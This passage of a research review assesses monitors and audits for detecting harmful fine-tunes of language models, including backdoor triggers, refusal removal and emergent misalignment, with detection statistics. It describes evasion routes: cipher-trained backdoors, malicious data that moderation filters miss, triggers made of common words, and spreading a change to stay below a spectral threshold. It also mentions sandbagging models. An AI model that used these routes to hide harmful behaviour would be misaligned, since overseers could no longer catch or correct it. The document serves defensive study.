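while the refusal direction used for comparison is $r_{\text{chat}}$ itself. A high cosine is to be expected unless the base model already separates the two kinds of prompt strongly. The contrast is still useful to an operator, because it removes changes in style and format that affect all prompts. It needs one set of harmful and one set of harmless prompts, but no labelled checkpoints.

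Nakamura also tested whether the largest directions of the change affect behaviour. Removing three of them lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama, while removing three random directions left it at 94% or higher. In Llama, however, removing the second-largest direction alone had almost no effect. A direction's size is therefore an unreliable guide to how much refusal depends on it, and a monitor that tracked only the largest directions could miss a smaller one that is important for refusal.

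### Low rank is common

Ordinary concepts also produce low rank, so a low-rank change does not by itself indicate tampering. Nakamura applied the same count to the differences between English and French and between questions and statements. These contrasts took about 32 to 35 components in Llama, compared with 12 for the change on harmful requests, and about 31 to 37 in Gemma, compared with 17. All of these counts are around 1% or less of the available dimensions. On harmless factual questions, the change from base to chat model was also concentrated, with about 24 components in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen.

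Even the modest gap between refusal and the other concepts can't serve as a warning sign, because the low-rank change in these models made them safer. Adding or removing refusal could produce a change of the same rank.

The rank of a change doesn't measure how robust a behaviour is either. Nakamura trained small networks with 128 hidden dimensions to follow a safety rule, using a penalty to spread the change over more directions. The change had the same rank in two versions, about 40% of the maximum. After Nakamura removed 40 directions, one version still followed the rule every time, while the other followed it only 10% of the time.

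### What the weight difference reveals

Weights offer another way to compare two models, and one that doesn't require prompts that show the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the difference between a fine-tuned weight matrix and the original,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

For an input $a$, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by $\Delta W a$. The vectors $u_i$ with the largest singular values $\sigma_i$ are the output directions that the update can change most. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from two matrices in each layer, the ones that produce the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward block.

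Their monitor runs while the model is in use. It records the cosine between each token's activation and each of these directions, and keeps the highest and lowest values seen in ordinary conversations. An input that falls outside the range on any direction triggers an alarm, and the range then widens to include it.

This method needs no labels or examples of the trigger, because the directions come from subtracting two sets of weights and the ranges come from ordinary use. That is an advantage because a user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing the activations along chosen directions. Directions built from the trigger worked better than those built from general questions, which worked no better than random ones.

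Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests.

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered inputs flagged | False positives in ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four models | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, fifth model | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 45 models | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, five models | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The detection range of 93% to 100% in the paper's text excludes the fifth LoRA model, which had a low detection rate. That model's trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the chats used to set the normal ranges. Zhong and Raghunathan think this caused the low rate, and detection was much better when they repeated the run with other trigger words. A monitor that learns from everyday use will treat a trigger as normal if the trigger occurs there often enough.

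The false positive rate has a simple bound. If $n$ inputs are interchangeable, the newest has a chance of $1/n$ of setting a new high on a given direction and $1/n$ of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so the bound only guarantees a rate below 1% after 256,000 inputs. The true rate can fall below that much sooner, because one strange input may set records on many directions at once. The bound also assumes the kind of conversation stays the same, so a change in what users ask for could cause a burst of false alarms.

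The directions were much more useful than the size of the change. On the five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor, which uses the weight directions, with one based on the size of the difference between the two models' activations. At a false positive rate of 2%, the size-based monitor caught 97% and 96% of triggered inputs in two of the five, but only 12%, 52% and 20% in the others. Their monitor caught at least 98.7% in all five.

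Rare behaviours are also hard to find from variance in activations because they account for little of it, as refusal does when few reference prompts are harmful. In one of these models, principal component analysis separated triggered prompts from the rest when it included 313 triggered prompts, but failed with 10. A weight direction separated the two groups cleanly, but it was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so a monitor that used only the top direction from each matrix would have missed it.

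### Flagged inputs and flagged models

These detection rates measure how well the monitor recognised prompts that trigger a backdoor in models already known to have one. An operator deciding whether to release a checkpoint cannot rely on the monitor to reveal a backdoor, because it detects one only when someone uses the trigger. A harmless fine-tune also has top singular vectors, and an unusual but innocent request can fall outside their normal ranges.

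This monitor may be poor at detecting deliberate refusal removal. The removal has no trigger, and the conversations that set the normal ranges include attempts to get harmful answers, so the altered behaviour could fall within the normal range from the start. An auditor may do better to check whether the top directions of the weight difference align with the original model's refusal direction. A match would show that someone had changed refusal, but not whether refusal had become stronger or weaker, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The auditor could settle that by asking the model a few harmful questions.

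Zhong and Raghunathan tried a broader version of this audit on ordinary chat models. They ran a million conversations through OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, found the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and had a language model summarise what those conversations had in common. The summaries mentioned refusal for about 5% of the directions in Qwen and Llama and 1.6% in OLMo. They mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

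The list of directions was incomplete, though. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no direction's summary mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest, plausibly, that fine-tuning data can include content that doesn't change behaviour much. An auditor still can't conclude that training had no effect on a topic just because the top directions don't include it.

Comparing individual neurons gives more detail. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Shone and Dunlap studied models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's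 seemingly unrelated output (subliminal learning). The comparison helped them find the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they used it to build auditing methods that work from the weights.

Changed neurons are easier to interpret than a singular vector, because an auditor can look up what made each one fire in the base model. Shone and Dunlap find that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so descriptions of neurons in the base model should often still apply. But a person or another model has to read the descriptions and judge whether the change is harmful. Harmless fine-tuning also changes neurons, so the number of changed neurons would have the same weakness as drift size.

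### A test that depends on harmful updates being concentrated

Gupta proposes to remove that judgement by testing the spectrum of the weight difference directly. The proposal is entirely theoretical and includes no experiments. It models an update as random noise plus a signal made of $r$ directions. For a matrix with $p$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m$ is no larger than $p$, let $\gamma = m/p$ and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each noise entry. As the matrix grows, the eigenvalues of $\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W/p$ that come from noise fill a band with an upper edge at

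$$\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2.$$

Let $\theta$ be the strength of a signal direction relative to the noise. By a known result in random matrix theory, the direction produces an eigenvalue above this edge only if $\theta > \sqrt{\gamma}$. The eigenvalue then lies at

$$\sigma^2(1+\theta)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\Big).$$

Now fix the total strength $\tau$ and divide it equally among $r$ directions. Each has strength $\tau/r$, so the signal is visible only if

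$$r < \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\gamma}}.$$

For a square attention matrix, $\gamma$ is 1 and the noise eigenvalues end at $4\sigma^2$. If the total strength $\tau$ is 16, a signal spread over 8 directions has a strength of 2 in each and produces eigenvalues at $4.5\sigma^2$, just above the noise. A signal with the same total strength spread over 32 directions produces no eigenvalues above the noise. The critical rank is 16 for this matrix and about 26 for a typical feed-forward matrix, which is less square.

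The theorem would separate harmful from harmless fine-tuning only if harmful updates were concentrated in a few directions and harmless updates of equal strength were spread over many. Gupta acknowledges that this premise is untested. The test controls its false positive rate only for updates that are pure noise. Harmless fine-tuning teaches the model something, so its updates are not pure noise and could trigger the test far more often.

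Some evidence supports the part of the premise about harmful fine-tuning. Models misaligned by different datasets have converged on similar directions, and a rank-one adapter can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Full fine-tuning on the same data might still spread the change more widely.

The claim that harmless updates have higher rank looks weaker. Nakamura found low-rank activation changes on harmless questions, and Zhong and Raghunathan found directions for emoji, mathematics and image prompts near the top of the weight differences in ordinary chat models. Neither result is decisive, because neither study compared harmful and harmless updates of equal strength. ROME, a knowledge-editing method, is a clearer counterexample to any general rule because it can correct a single fact with a rank-one change to one matrix.

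One way to test the premise, according to Gupta, would be to fine-tune the same base model twice, once on harmful data and once on harmless data, with an otherwise identical recipe, and check whether the two updates fall on opposite sides of the critical rank. This would require full fine-tuning, because LoRA limits the rank in advance and leaves no band of noise for a signal to stand out from.

The two updates also need to be the same size, and Gupta suggests rescaling them if they aren't. Rescaling doesn't help with this test, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. If longer training makes the signal stand out more, the test could just be detecting the longer run. It would be better to compare checkpoints where the two runs have moved the weights equally far after similar amounts of training.

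The choice of harmless data matters just as much. Datasets that cause emergent misalignment are usually narrow, so if the harmless run used a broad mixture of instructions, a difference in rank could come from narrow training alone. A fairer comparison would use identical prompts with harmful and harmless answers, as Nghiem and colleagues did. It would also include harmless runs on a single subject or writing style, and several seeds of each kind of run. If the narrow harmless runs also produced eigenvalues above the noise, the test would flag them too. Even if the test clearly separated harmful from harmless runs, Gupta acknowledges that someone could evade it by training the model to spread a harmful change over enough directions to stay below the threshold.

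## From statistic to alarm

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service, or a website that hosts other people's models, may have thousands of checkpoints to screen. Testing them all thoroughly would be expensive, so an alarm that takes little computing could help the operator decide which to test first. Its value depends on how many of its warnings are false and on whether some other simple check would work better.

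### True and false alarms among 10,000 checkpoints

Suppose an operator has 10,000 checkpoints, of which 1%, or 100, are dangerous. Let $\pi$ be the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, $\beta$ the false negative rate and $\alpha$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are true is then

$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

The table applies the error rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured for emergent misalignment.

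| Statistic | Alarms | True alarms | Share true | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 296 | 98 | 33% | 2 |
| Drift norm | 274 | 76 | 28% | 24 |
| LoRA norm, single number | 1,703 | 50 | 3% | 50 |

Even the best of these monitors would raise two false alarms for every correct one if dangerous checkpoints were much rarer than in the original test. In that test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms were correct.

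An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. An operator who tested 296 checkpoints at random would expect to find three dangerous ones. Choosing checkpoints by the seven traits finds about 33 times as many dangerous ones per test, while choosing them by the LoRA norm finds only three times as many.

The counts are rough because the 95% confidence interval for the trait monitor's false positive rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%, or 40 to 436 false alarms in 10,000 checkpoints. Alarms cluster within runs, so several may need only one investigation. At 13 checkpoints per run, the 10,000 checkpoints would come from about 770 runs. In the original test, none of the 12 runs that stayed safe triggered the trait monitor, but with so few runs, the true share of harmless runs that would trigger it could be as high as 22%.

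### What public fine-tunes look like

The 1% in this example is an assumption, and real fine-tunes differ from research datasets in ways that could change the error rates too. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected 2,688 public fine-tunes of four small base models from Hugging Face. Only 1,298 had descriptions that mentioned fine-tuning or safety. They used a language model to read these descriptions and found that 362 named the training dataset and 147 documented a safety-related aim or precaution. Someone who hosts such models therefore usually can't inspect the training data or repeat the run.

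Han and Takahashi compared 11 of the small fine-tunes with the official chat models on 15 benchmarks. Safety scores ranged from 14 points worse to 18 points better. The model that lost 14 points was trained on a content-safety dataset, and the one that gained 18 also accepted far fewer harmless requests. A version whose developer had deliberately removed refusal lost only 2 points, perhaps because every model received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers chose the models for variety and included some intentionally unsafe ones, so the results don't show what share of public fine-tunes is dangerous.

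Across 12 models, the cosine between the original and current refusal directions correlated only weakly with overall degradation (rank correlation −0.23). Measuring at another layer, or averaging over more tokens, could change the cosine by about 0.5. One larger model had an adapter designed to make it comply with harmful requests, but the cosine was exactly 1.00 at layer 28, where Han and Takahashi measured it, because the adapter changed only layers 48 to 63. They conclude that these correlations "do not support a deployment gate". However, their degradation score also includes general ability and refusals of harmless requests, so the cosine might track harmful answers better than it tracks the combined score.

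The share of dangerous models also depends on the definition of danger. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five fields. The refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.3 to 64.5 percentage points, and both extremes came from training on code. If an operator counts any loss of refusal as dangerous, nearly every fine-tune qualifies and an alarm adds little information. An alarm is more useful for rarer outcomes, such as a severe loss of refusal or emergent misalignment.

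### Computing costs and calibration costs

Reading $N$ prompts of $L$ tokens each takes computation roughly proportional to $NL$. A behavioural evaluation also generates $G$ tokens per answer, which makes the total roughly proportional to $N(L+G)$, and a judge then has to read every answer. With 50-token prompts and 300-token answers, the model processes seven times as many tokens as it would by reading the prompts alone. Generation is also slower per token, because the model has to produce each answer one token at a time.

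Wang reported seven seconds per measurement for a small model, so 10,000 measurements would take about 19 hours on one consumer graphics card. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which audits models for poisoned training data, reports about 0.21 hours per additional model on a data-centre card, mostly spent generating answers. At that rate, 10,000 audits would take about 2,100 hours. The two figures come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

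Calibration can use up this saving. Nghiem and colleagues needed up to 44,928 labelled answers to calibrate monitors for four base models. Testing all 10,000 checkpoints in the example with the same 72 questions would take 720,000 answers, while calibrating the monitor and testing only the 296 flagged checkpoints would take about 66,000. But each base model needs its own calibration. If the checkpoints came from 63 or more base models, calibration and follow-up tests would take more answers than testing every checkpoint, even without counting the compute needed to train the calibration runs.

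A host could focus on popular base models, since Han and Takahashi found 3,353 fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B alone. But those fine-tunes come from many developers using different training methods, and a monitor calibrated on LoRA runs needed a new threshold for full fine-tuning.

### Small behavioural tests

Held-out loss is already a strong alternative to geometry statistics for detecting lost capability. For harmful behaviour, the simplest alternative is a short test at each checkpoint. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 6% of the time and the operator asks it 50 questions. If one misaligned answer triggers an alarm, the test catches this model about 95% of the time, but it also flags 22% of models whose true rate is 0.5%. If the alarm requires two misaligned answers, the test catches 81% of models with the 6% rate and flags 2.6% of those with the 0.5% rate.

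The second version has error rates close to those of the drift norm, and it needs no calibration runs or access to hidden states. But the calculation assumes independent answers and a perfect judge, and real tests are noisier. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that safety scores varied, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and how much randomness the tester allowed in the answers.

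A short test can also miss a problem because it uses the wrong prompts. One of Seth and colleagues' medical fine-tunes refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard set but 22.1% in another. They also describe a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions, whose refusals of general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to elicit unlawful discrimination in lending, its refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. The model already handled these lending prompts poorly before fine-tuning, and a general test would have missed most of the further decline.

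### Screening the training data

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can filter the data before training starts, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal can get through the filter.

Attackers can exploit this gap. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation filter on the datasets for eight known attacks, and it flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset, where 1% of the examples were malicious and the rest were ordinary, the filter flagged some of the ordinary examples but none of the malicious ones.

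### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues then gave the whole investigation to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. This auditing agent could read the training data, query the original and fine-tuned models, run tests and write code. At the end, it gave the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious and five harmless fine-tunes.

An agent can find attacks that a fixed test misses. In one attack, the training data teach the model a cipher, and the model then gives harmful answers only to requests written in that cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from a few training examples, sent an encoded request and decoded the harmful reply. The table shows how often audits of malicious fine-tunes led to an alarm, at three false positive rates.

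| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a test adapted to the attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and both models, with a second agent reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

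The 1% column allows one false alarm in 100 audits, but those audits covered only five harmless models, so it is weak evidence of the false alarm rate across a wide range of customers' fine-tunes. Some false alarms were also justified, because a fine-tune that the researchers had labelled harmless sometimes answered harmful requests.

An audit using the training data and both models cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. The version with ten audits would cost at least $10. At these prices, a company could audit every finished fine-tune, though probably not every checkpoint. Current models are also much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so an agent built on a current model might detect more.

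Giving an agent access to hidden states doesn't necessarily help. *AuditBench* (2026) tested agents on 56 models with hidden behaviours. Tools that use the models' internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models but made little difference for another. The best tools used only the models' answers.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later improved on those results by training a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own learned behaviour. With this adapter, an agent identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts on the same 56 models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. On nine models attacked with ciphers, the adapter's reports led to the correct answer 57.8% of the time.

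These success rates are not comparable with the ones in the table, because every model tested had a behaviour to find and a test counted as a success if any of five or ten guesses was right. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often produces reports of behaviours that a model doesn't have. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately underperformed reported that behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from models trained to do other things. Applying the adapter to a new model takes little computing, but training it required almost 600 fine-tuned models with known behaviours.

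### Comparing warnings at the same false positive rate

The best tool in the table of audits depends on the false positive rate allowed. Using all the tools gives the highest detection rate at 1% false positives but one of the lowest at zero, so a detection rate means little without its false positive rate.

*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) gives an example from financial markets. One detector raised an alarm in 4 of 16 crisis periods and another in only 1. But the first also raised an alarm in 14 of 38 control periods, compared with 5 for the second, so the first was more likely to raise an alarm in a control period than in a crisis.

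Mullett accepted a detector only if its false positive rate was between 3% and 7%. None of the detectors qualified, including Mullett's own, which never went off at its planned setting. The rule is too rigid for practical use. It rejects detectors with false positive rates below 3%, and with 38 control periods, only a detector with exactly two false alarms could pass. It makes more sense to set every detector to the same false positive rate and compare how much each one catches.

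By that standard, the comparison between the seven traits and the drift norm is fair, since both flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints. The persona vector is harder to compare with them because its false positive rate was 25.5%, which would produce about 2,500 false alarms among the 10,000 checkpoints. An operator would have to use healthy runs kept separate from the final test to raise its threshold until it flagged 2% of safe checkpoints, and then count what it missed.

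### Alarms as a first stage

In the most practical arrangement, the operator computes the statistic at every checkpoint and runs a fuller evaluation when it triggers an alarm. The fuller evaluation asks more questions, including some specific to the model's intended use, and may also involve an auditing agent. Nghiem and colleagues recommend this use and call their monitor a canary.

The second stage limits what the whole system can catch. Suppose the second stage is an auditing agent that detects 56.2% of dangerous models and flags 1% of safe ones, and that its errors are independent of the monitor's. It would confirm about 55 of the 98 true alarms from the seven traits and about two of the 198 false ones. Almost all confirmed alarms would be correct, but the system would miss about 45 of the 100 dangerous checkpoints. Because the second stage examines only 296 checkpoints instead of 10,000,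 the operator can put more resources into each audit and use a much more sensitive one.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that a model is safe. If the measured error rates held, a checkpoint that raised no alarm on the seven traits would have about a 0.02% chance of being dangerous, down from 1%. With the LoRA norm, the chance would fall only to 0.6%. If the monitor had stopped working, as it did when Nghiem and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5 14B without recalibrating it, the chance would still be 1%. These statistics may also miss hidden backdoors and models that recognise tests. Every model therefore needs a behavioural evaluation before release, whether or not an alarm has sounded. Seth and colleagues include this check in their software, which releases a model only after it meets set safety thresholds.

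Fully evaluating a random sample of the checkpoints that raised no alarm can reveal a failed monitor. If 1% of these checkpoints were dangerous, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous checkpoint. This would roughly double the number of evaluations in the example. A check that takes less work is to run a deliberately harmful fine-tune through the monitor whenever the base model or training method changes, and see whether it triggers the alarm.
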